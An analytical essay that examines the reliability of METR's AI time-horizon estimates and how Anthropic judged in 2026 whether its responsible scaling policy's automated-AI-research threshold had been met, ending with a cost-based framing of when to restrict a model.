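Turning failures into passes can, surprisingly, shorten a model's time horizon, because the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, while real agents occasionally fail them. METR chooses the curve that makes the observed results most likely, and a failure counts heavily against a curve under which it was very unlikely. One failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% lowers the log-likelihood about as much as ten results that each had a predicted probability of 50%, since ln 1,000 is about ten times ln 2.

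A shallower curve avoids this penalty by predicting more failures on easy tasks. But it falls more slowly on long tasks, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. A curve with a slope of 0.6 and a horizon of 12 hours predicts about 82% success on one-hour tasks. A curve with the same success rate at one hour but a slope of 0.8 would reach 50% at about six and a half hours. Failures on very long tasks would normally rule out the shallower curve, but METR's suite had no tasks over 30 hours.

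The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had a similar effect. The old fitting method penalised the square of the slope, so it favoured shallow curves. This tended to shorten the 50% horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones, which is why the correction lowered recent estimates and changed earlier ones less.

Barry also tried curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and methods that assume no particular shape, such as a rolling average. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The two horizons move in opposite directions because a steeper curve brings them closer together.

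To compare the methods, Barry left out one task family at a time and predicted each model's results on it from the rest. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. This is a good but not conclusive reason to prefer the estimate of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 over the 12-hour estimate, because the test averages over many models and tasks, and most of the tasks are much shorter than eight hours.

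### A few research tasks

About 15% of the tasks in METR's suite are public, including all five AI research problems from RE-Bench, so a model could have seen them in training. Removing the public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by 5–10%, but cut Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of this drop came from RE-Bench. On the four RE-Bench problems that Claude Opus 4.5 had not always solved, the average success rate rose from 25% to 97% with Opus 4.6. For example, Opus 4.5 repaired a network with scrambled embeddings half the time, and Opus 4.6 did so every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at optimisation, which these problems require.

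The successes therefore seem real, but they came on a narrow kind of work. The higher estimate may better indicate how well the model could speed up a training program, while the lower one may be better for software work in general.

*How to game the METR plot* (2025) noted that only 14 tasks in the suite at the time took people between one and four hours. It argued that a developer could therefore manipulate the results by training its model on similar machine-learning and security problems, because passing one or two more tasks would noticeably lengthen the model's horizon. The post doesn't show that any developer has done this.

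Removing every doubtful task isn't a good solution either. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors calculated that using only 32 of the original 170 tasks would make the error bars about 2.3 times as wide (the square root of 170/32). METR had already spent more than $150,000 on timing people on tasks, and had made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable.

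### Noise in the human times

Estimates of how long a task takes a person are uncertain. Barry compared repeated attempts by different people on the same tasks and found that about 80% of individual times were within a factor of three of the task's true length. For tasks with only a researcher's estimate, which include most of the longest ones, about 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four.

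These errors don't simply cancel, because the tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be the ones whose lengths METR has overestimated. Suppose several tasks each take eight hours, but their recorded times range from two to 32 hours. An agent that passes half of them will pass about half of those recorded as 32 hours, so it will appear able to do much longer work than it can.

Barry estimated the size of this bias with a method called SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). It adds more noise to the human times, measures how much the time horizons change, and extends the pattern backwards to estimate what the horizons would be with no noise. For the standard curve, the correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36% with all tasks and by 26% with only private ones. Models before Claude Opus 4.5 had 50% horizons well inside the range of task lengths, and the correction made little difference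 to them.

The correction is very uncertain. Adding as much noise as the data already contained sometimes had no effect on the horizon of Opus 4.6 and sometimes increased it by 150%. Barry could not rule out any true reduction from zero to 60%. A simpler check, which capped recorded task lengths at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10–15%, so a few tasks with greatly overestimated lengths can't be the main reason for the long horizons.

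Uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14% in ErnestScribbler's November 2026 re-analysis. Individual times are noisy, but independent errors largely average out over many tasks. Errors shared by all the tasks don't average out, so if METR's timings were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

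Counting failed human attempts pushes the estimates the other way. METR uses only the times of people who succeeded, but when someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for these failures raised time horizons by 28–47%. In a January 2026 note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa agreed that counting them would lengthen the estimated task times, but explained that METR left them out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons (METR, 2026). The best correction is probably somewhere between ignoring all the failures and counting them all.

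If the corrections for noise and for failed attempts were both right, they would largely offset each other. A 36% reduction followed by a 28–47% increase leaves the horizon 6–18% lower than before. The published estimate for Opus 4.6 could then be nearly right, even though it includes neither correction. Nobody has yet fitted both corrections together, so this is only a rough calculation.

### Whose time counts

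Witkin, in *Against the METR graph* (2026), makes the more basic objection that the original study timed the wrong people, a small group of engineers recruited mainly through METR employees' professional networks. For the main set of software tasks, the study had 286 successful human attempts on 97 tasks, or about three per task, and the same person often did several tasks.

Witkin also argued that paying these engineers $50–100 an hour encouraged them to work slowly. METR paid bonuses for success and for being the fastest, but Witkin thought engineers were too unlikely to win the speed bonus for it to matter. This seems overstated, because with three or four people on a task, each had a reasonable chance of being the fastest, and the bonus equaled the hourly rate times the average time people spent on the task. The pay scheme may still have lengthened the times, but nobody has measured by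 how much.

The evidence on expertise is stronger. METR found that its own staff were 5 to 18 times faster than outside engineers on problems from METR's codebase. In a sample of 50 recordings, the outside engineers spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent a substantial part of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

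If the same gap applied to the whole suite, a horizon of 12 hours for an outside engineer would be 40 minutes to 2.4 hours for an insider. The gap is probably smaller on most of METR's tasks, because METR designed them to need little background knowledge. But the right comparison depends on the question. A company deciding whether an agent could replace its AI researchers should consider how long the work takes those researchers, who already know the code.

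METR did not comment on these criticisms before the article appeared. Kwa's note addresses some of them, though it doesn't mention Witkin. In the note, METR accepts that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people it timed, and that different conventions for human times could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. METR argues that consistency matters more, because the study was mainly meant to measure the growth rate. Adding independent noise to the human times had little effect on that rate.

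Witkin's argument that models might have memorised the answers has held up less well. Witkin found that 21 of the 35 task families checked had public tasks or public solutions. If models had memorised the answers, their time horizons should fall when METR leaves out the public tasks, but for almost every model they hardly fall. Witkin's prediction that confidence intervals for the human times would be enormous is half right. The interval for a single task can be very wide, but ErnestScribbler's result suggests that the effect on a time horizon is modest unless the errors are shared.

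### Measuring difficulty instead of time

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 26 AI models with item-response theory, a set of methods that exam designers use to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of questions together. In their simpler version, an AI's chance of success p on a task that takes a person time t is

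ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Each AI has its own ability α, but all AIs share the slope β and the function f, which converts human time into difficulty. METR's method makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve that can bend, and theirs never falls. Their fuller version also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, partly depending on their task family.

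One re-analysis found that tasks get only slightly harder for AI models as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. An AI whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold.

On all 12 measures, the new fits were better on average than a logistic curve with a shared slope at predicting results on unseen task families. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these models' estimates moved outside METR's 95% intervals. For most individual models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

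For the strongest models, the three curves nearly coincide, so the flat stretch doesn't explain any error in their horizons. This is somewhat reassuring about the shape of the curve, but it doesn't support the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. Nguyen and Fithian compared their fits with the shared-slope version of METR's method, which gave a lower estimate of about 8 hours 20 minutes in Barry's analysis. They also assumed that the recorded human times were accurate and the tasks representative, and Witkin disputes both.

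Their analysis also shows that METR learns little from repeated runs. If runs were independent given the time a task takes humans, the shared-slope curve predicts that about 60% of sets of runs by one AI on one task would all pass or all fail. The actual share was 83%. Tasks of the same length evidently differ a lot in how hard they are for a particular AI, so the fuller model gives less weight to extra runs on the same task.

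Nguyen and Fithian warn that the line may not stay straight beyond 30 hours, where the data end. Difficulty could level off again or start to rise steeply. A model with an estimated horizon of 80 hours might then be barely more capable than one at 40 hours, or far more capable, and the standard method would not distinguish these cases.

### The dispute over 80% horizons

Jonas Moss argued in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because METR ignores differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length.

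The argument depends on the difference between an agent's chance of success on a task of typical difficulty and its success rate on a random task. Suppose that, among tasks of a given length, a third are of average difficulty, a third are much easier, and a third are much harder, by equal amounts on the logistic scale. If the agent has an 80% chance on the average tasks, 99% on the easier ones and 17% on the harder ones, its success rate on a random task of that length is only 65%. The rate is below 80% because the easier tasks raise the agent's chance by only 19 percentage points, while the harder ones lower it by 63. When the chance on an average task is 50%, the two effects cancel, so the 50% horizon stays the same.

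Moss estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes on typical tasks and 0.8 minutes on random ones. METR's estimate was about 15 minutes. The figure for random tasks matters more in practice, as Moss says, because nobody knows in advance which tasks will be hard for the AI.

Kwa replied that METR's curve already includes this effect. METR fits the curve to every run on every task of a given length, including the unusually hard ones, and never calculates what a typical task is. Moss accepted that describing METR's method as measuring typical tasks had been a mistake, but still doubted that it measured random ones. Barry's separate model used the random-task definition, and its 80% horizons for recent models were about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that Moss's model treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

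A local regression in METR's March note allows a more direct check. It estimates the average success rate on tasks of similar length without assuming anything about typical difficulty. Working back from the noise-adjusted figures gives Claude Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes by this method, compared with about 70 from METR's standard curve. If METR's figure were ten times too long for a random task in its suite, the local regression should have given a far lower result. The claim of a tenfold error is therefore probably wrong, although a twofold error in either direction remains plausible.

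### When errors cancel and when they don't

These re-analyses change the estimated growth rate much less. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. Moss estimated it at 4.3 months, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1, which matches METR's estimate of 131 days. Nguyen and Fithian found that their estimates of AI ability, after rescaling, followed METR's time horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996).

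In METR's formula, success depends only on the ratio of a task's length to the agent's horizon, so if every recorded time is twice the true one, every estimated horizon is also doubled. The ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same, as does the doubling time.

An error that grows with task length doesn't cancel completely. If true times are proportional to recorded times raised to a power a, the true doubling time is the estimated one divided by a. For example, METR's times might be correct for one-minute tasks but five times too long for eight-hour tasks, because experts would save much more time on long ones. Then a is 0.74, and a doubling time of 131 days becomes about 177, though growth is still exponential. Witkin expects an error of this kind. ErnestScribbler raised a related possibility, that METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers, but could not test it without more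 data from METR.

METR answers that its tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even a large error at one end has a limited effect on the long-run trend. This argument is weaker for recent growth. The time horizon doubled 7.7 times between GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) and Opus 4.6 (12 hours). If Opus 4.6's horizon is actually six hours, the average doubling took 15% longer than METR estimated. But the horizon doubled only 3.6 times between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (one hour) and Opus 4.6, so the same error would mean that the average doubling in that period took 39% longer. METR acknowledges this problem in Kwa's note, where Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that errors in the long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

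An error also distorts the comparison between two models when it affects one more than the other. Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to have about 2.4 times the horizon of Opus 4.5, at 12 hours compared with about five. Without the public tasks, the ratio falls to about 1.4. Noise in the human times has a similar effect, because it inflates the horizons of models near the limit of the suite much more than those of weaker models.

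METR resamples the tasks separately for each model, so the published intervals don't show how certain a comparison between two models is. Two intervals can overlap widely even if one model does better in nearly every sample of tasks. A proper comparison would draw the same tasks for both models in each resample and record the ratio of their horizons. METR expects the resulting error bars to be only "a bit smaller", which suggests that models differ considerably in which tasks are hard for them.

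A steady past trend is also consistent with very different forecasts. Moss fitted four growth curves to METR's data, and they explained the past about equally well. The straight exponential reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, while a curve with accelerating growth reached it in November 2027. Another curve, which levels off, almost never reached it.

For a capability threshold, error in a model's estimated time horizon usually matters more than error in the trend, because the threshold doesn't move when METR's human times are wrong. The error would cancel only if the developer defined the threshold relative to another model on the same tasks, such as twice the horizon of a model it had already cleared.

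At the November 2026 rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error in the level shifts the estimated crossing date by about 4.3 months. If the threshold is eight times the current horizon, or three doublings away, a 10% error in the doubling time shifts the date by only about one month. In its January 2026 release of the current suite, METR (2026) warned that the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition", but even a 25% error would shift the date by less than three months at that distance. A 10% error in the doubling time would matter as much as the error in the level only if the threshold were about 12 doublings away, or roughly 4,000 times the current horizon.

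## Threshold judgments made on uncertain estimates

The most contested threshold judgment of 2026 was Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic defines this threshold partly by how much AI progress has sped up, so it has to compare a recent growth rate with an earlier one rather than measure a time horizon. Errors that affect all models equally cancel out of this comparison, but the recent rate covers only about a year and a small number of models. Five days before the announcement, METR had published an estimate whose plausible range extended well above and below the threshold.

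### How Anthropic words its threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Under the policy, a company meets the threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the earlier rate. It must also find it plausible that automated research is a substantial cause, so that continuing the trend "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration".

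Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one year. In the policy's hypothetical normal year, computing power for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, a year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years' worth of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3).

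The earlier rate has to be the fastest Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. This guards against a false positive when progress is only recovering from a slow period. In July, Anthropic also excluded the case in which AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stays constant or slows. The company wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, but concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

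The policy doesn't give a confidence level, a minimum number of models or runs, or a rule for an estimate whose interval includes 2. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to decide. It has some reason to avoid fixed rules, since a test can become useless within months. But "expect", "plausible" and "seems likely" are three different standards of evidence, and two careful people could apply them to the same data and reach different conclusions.

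### How METR estimated the speed-up

METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. It took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

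The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It dated unreleased models from when most employees got access. METR's main analysis put the speed-up, the later rate divided by the earlier one, at 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

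A few points on the index change this ratio a lot. The commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. The speed-up would fall from 1.9 to 1.7 if the index overstated the last year's gain by three points, or if the fair baseline were 17 points a year instead of 15. METR noted that a relatively slow stretch before late 2025 could have made the later rise look larger.

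The recent trend also rests on few models. dprkay, discussing METR's graph, lists 11 models or early versions of models from after October 2025. Two of the unreleased ones have the same dates as public models, so dprkay takes them to be variants of those models. If so, they add less information than two unrelated models would, just as tasks from one family add less than unrelated tasks.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models, so it is more like an interval for a fixed set of tasks than one for the whole pool. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its assumption about how difficulty is distributed among the test tasks, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Adding other developers' models gave an estimate of 1.4. METR suggested that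 the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

The policy doesn't specify whose progress counts, so the figure of 1.4 may be relevant. If "AI progress" means progress across the industry, the threshold looks some way off.

Most of the METR team concluded from all the evidence that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR added that a factor nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports this range as a confidence interval, but the range is a judgment, and no confidence level was calculated for it.

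The narrower interval, 1.5 to 2.8, also leaves the answer uncertain. If we treat it as a spread of plausible values around 1.9, the chance that the true speed-up exceeds 2 is about 40%. The data are good evidence of some speed-up but almost no help in distinguishing 1.9 from 2.1.

### What outside refits change

Much of the disagreement about the graph concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which scored far above Anthropic's earlier models. A single large jump can look like a change in slope if later models start from the new level. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, argues that Anthropic may have used unusually large computing power for the model, in which case progress could slow again. It also warns that Anthropic may optimise for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores.

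To test this, dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph with different trend lines. One version used only Anthropic's largest type of model at each time and included a jump at Mythos Preview. The slope after the jump was still 1.63 times the earlier slope. Letting the slope change ten weeks after an early version of Mythos became available gave a ratio of 1.69. The delay allows for the time researchers need to learn to use a better model and train the next one with its help.

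These are rough fits to a published picture, and dprkay chose among them partly by what seemed plausible. Still, a reasonable analyst can get a figure clearly below 2 from the same points. The fits also make it unlikely that the Mythos jump explains everything. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one jump and an otherwise unchanged pace, but thinks the newer internal models rule this out. METR also found that the unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

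A fit to the smaller Opus models alone rises even faster, at 34.8 points a year. As dprkay points out, this can't continue for long, because the Opus models would overtake the larger Mythos ones. The Opus models may be catching up by learning from Mythos's outputs, so part of their recent rise could be temporary. dprkay guesses that the speed-up was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and had only recently reached 2.

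### Whether AI is the cause

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It thought other non-AI factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. Anthropic staff disagreed on AI's share, and one interviewee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Another explanation, from the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024, is that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. OpenAI's progress on the public version of the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, since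 agents were much weaker in 2024.

The first half of this account has good support. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several kinds of curve to earlier data and compared how well each predicted results not used in the fit. It found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of ability, apparently because of reasoning models. The second half is harder to judge, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up.

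Even if nostalgebraist is partly right, the standard in Anthropic's policy could still be met, because it only requires it to be plausible that automation is a substantial cause. To refute that, nostalgebraist would have to show that AI's contribution is implausible or minor, which is difficult given the interviews and usage data.

A bigger problem is that the policy, read strictly, requires progress to be double the fastest earlier rate and also, apparently, double the rate Anthropic would expect now without significant help from AI. Suppose the earlier rate was 1, the current rate is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the difference. Progress without AI would then run at 1.2, and the current rate would be only 1.7 times that. For progress to be at least double both rates, the total speed-up over the earlier rate would have to be about 2.7, which is within METR's range but far above its central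 estimate. Anthropic may not intend such a demanding test, but the example shows how much the verdict can depend on the policy's wording.

The policy's last condition is that the trend should lead to even greater acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson thinks METR's findings make the first link look much stronger than expected, but the other two only a little stronger. More labour may not help much if researchers lack the computing power to run their experiments. Davidson concludes that whether AI progress would keep accelerating once AI did all the research "could still go either way".

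Davidson asks whether the loop could sustain itself with a fixed amount of computing power, which is a harder condition to meet than the one in Anthropic's policy. Computing power is still growing. METR saw no significant bottleneck over the next year, but it wasn't confident about this, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

### What readers could not check

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted information. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

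Anthropic redacted the details because it thought they could help other developers speed up. This is a serious reason, because faster progress at less careful companies is one of the dangers the threshold is meant to limit. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

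METR controlled its own methods and conclusions and saw far more than outsiders normally do, but it did not test the unreleased models itself. The graph's evidence for a speed-up of 2 is a ratio of two slopes, and several reasonable analyses disagree about it. Readers who trust METR have good reason to give that figure more weight than the graph alone supports.

### How the judgment changed in three months

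In August, in one of the regular Risk Reports its policy requires, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR read a private version in which, by Brinsa's account, Anthropic was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

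The table combines these statements with later ones. The figures from the Opus and Haiku system cards (the safety documents released with new models) are as Mowshowitz reports them.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public Risk Report | Speed-up below 2, threshold not met |
| August | Private Risk Report | Central estimate just below 2, possibly above |
| Late September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | Speed-up of at least 1.5 |
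| By early November | Claude Haiku system card | Speed-up of about 1.7 |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | Speed-up of about 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met the threshold |
| 10 November | Anthropic's amended prospectus | Threshold met, based on expected future models |

The figures from 1.5 to 2 don't show that the speed-up grew over these weeks, because "at least 1.5" is a lower limit and the later numbers are estimates. Mowshowitz says the estimate rose from about 1.7 to the index's 1.9 because METR included recent internal models. Adding models changed the estimate, just as adding tasks changes a time horizon.

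In early November, an earlier version of the investor prospectus said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra argued on 6 November, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), that METR's findings showed the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The argument takes at face value METR's central estimates that progress was about twice as fast and that AI was probably the main reason.

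Four days later, Anthropic declared in a filing that the threshold had been met, but on different grounds. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company based its decision on the general pace of its progress and its expectations for later models, not on its observations of current ones. The day before the filing, Anthropic had judged in the Mythos 5.2 system card that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card covers only one model while the filing is about the direction of the company's research.

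The word "expect" in the policy allows the company to prepare before the data are conclusive, which helps when safeguards take months to build and the measurement covers the previous year. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation, and the policy sets no point at which the company must form one. METR had judged it plausible that the mid-July models were already above the threshold. If they were, Anthropic's August conclusion was a false negative that stood for about three months.

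### When the tests no longer discriminate

Anthropic relied on the overall pace of progress partly because its more direct tests were becoming less informative. In August, according to Benzinga (2026), it said that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to "saturate", which made it less confident that the threshold had not been met. METR had the same problem with its time-horizon suite, and the title of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues describes the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure".

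When tests saturate, developers turn to staff surveys, expert judgment and signs of faster work. Each covers parts of research that automatically scored tasks leave out, and employees can describe the effects of models that outsiders have never used.

Surveys have serious weaknesses. The one in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report had a small sample and coarse questions, and METR found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The report also used internal research tests and internal monitoring for acceleration, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes how heavily it relied on non-public evidence. METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had seen only that evidence. It agreed that the risk was very low because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence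 of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

People may also misjudge how much AI helps them. *wunan's Shortform* discusses an Anthropic system card in which all the tests of AI research were close to saturation, while heavy users reported a median twofold productivity gain. wunan doubted the figure because an earlier METR study had found that people tend to overestimate such gains. Anthropic later reported a roughly fourfold gain from Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls that very unlikely if it means the equivalent of every technical employee doing everything four times as fast. By October, staff voting with emoji reactions in informal polls estimated, on average, a gain of about 12-fold from the best internal model. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

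Even an accurate survey would measure a different quantity from the one the threshold uses. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and computing power matter equally for research. If labour becomes L times as productive and computing power for experiments grows as before, algorithms improve √L times as fast. If algorithms and training compute normally contribute equally to progress, as in the policy's example, overall progress is (1 + √L)/2 times as fast.

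| Gain in labour | Speed-up in algorithms | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

On this model, a company whose staff were really four times as productive would still be well below the threshold. Cotra thinks the labour gain needed in late 2026 was nearer 10 times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The staff's estimate of 12 times seems to fit, but it is weak support for a speed-up of 2, because the model is crude and staff may have overestimated their gain. If they overestimated it by a factor of two, the overall speed-up would be only about 1.7.

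### Which number decides

Whether a developer acts on the central estimate or on one of its limits can matter more than any refinement of the data. METR's upper figure of 3 is 1.5 times its central estimate, and its lower figure of 1.3 is 0.65 times that estimate. If those proportions held and the threshold were 2, a developer that acted when the upper figure reached the threshold would act at a central estimate of 1.3. A developer that used the central estimate would act at 2, and one that used the lower figure would act at a central estimate of about 3.1.

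METR used something close to the upper-limit rule for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, when it judged the risk from a value near the top of its projected range. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy similarly required an "affirmative case" that models were far enough from a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons, although it had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. This approach guards against false negatives and has little downside while models are clearly below the threshold. Once models are near the threshold, however, a wide interval will almost always trigger precautions.

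Under the current policy, the threshold is met only if Anthropic determines that it is, and in August Anthropic judged it "not met" on the basis of a central estimate just below 2. The best argument for using the central estimate is that it keeps the threshold where the policy puts it. A company that acts at 1.3 because its measurements are poor has in effect lowered its threshold, which would then move whenever the measurements improved. But near the threshold, estimates of 1.97 and 2.03 lead to opposite verdicts even though no available method can tell them apart. METR suggested that describing the August result as roughly 2 would have been more informative than describing it as less than 2.

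Other developers have defined their thresholds differently. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 described its highest level of AI self-improvement partly as a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes Anthropic's threshold, but a similar result for OpenAI would fall entirely below OpenAI's fivefold threshold. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 referred to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without giving a number. That wording avoids false precision but leaves more to the company's judgment. Neither definition included a confidence level.

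### What follows from crossing

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

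For automated research, Anthropic's plans include ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development work that AI checks for problems, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. It recommends a higher standard for the industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. In limited cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, Anthropic commits to delaying development until it can make this argument. Otherwise, it doesn't promise to meet the standard alone.

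Anthropic's reason for the change is that if one company stops alone, the least careful developers may set the pace. Declaring the threshold met no longer triggers an automatic pause, so a declaration achieves less, but a false positive also disrupts Anthropic less. That should make the company more willing to declare the threshold met on uncertain evidence.

A model can speed up AI research inside a company without being released, so keeping it from the public is not a substitute for these measures. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic would not release an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos, but was not slowing development broadly.

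Anthropic must also commission an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model it has concluded is over the threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If they wrongly conclude that a model is below the threshold, that can remove the requirement for a review that might have caught the error. METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research anyway, but didn't publish its review until November. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also demand an outside review, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the trust had not done so.

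The November declaration didn't clearly bring the requirement into force. The requirement applies to specific models that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold, and Anthropic based its decision on models it had not yet built.

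## How unequal costs and wide uncertainty move the decision point

Restricting a model here means adding the stronger safeguards that a capability threshold calls for. A developer that restricts a model only when its central estimate reaches the threshold is treating a missed capability and a false alarm as equally harmful. If one is worse than the other, the developer should restrict the model at a different estimate, and how different depends partly on how wide its uncertainty is.

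### The action probability

Suppose a developer thinks its model is above the threshold with probability p. If it doesn't restrict the model, its expected loss is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a false negative. If it does restrict the model, its expected loss is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. Restricting is cheaper when the first loss is larger than the second, which happens when

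p > p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The cutoff p* is the probability above which restricting is warranted. If a false negative costs nine times as much as a false positive, p* is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Each cost is the difference between restricting and not restricting, so the cost of a false negative, C_FN, excludes any harm that the safeguards wouldn't have prevented.

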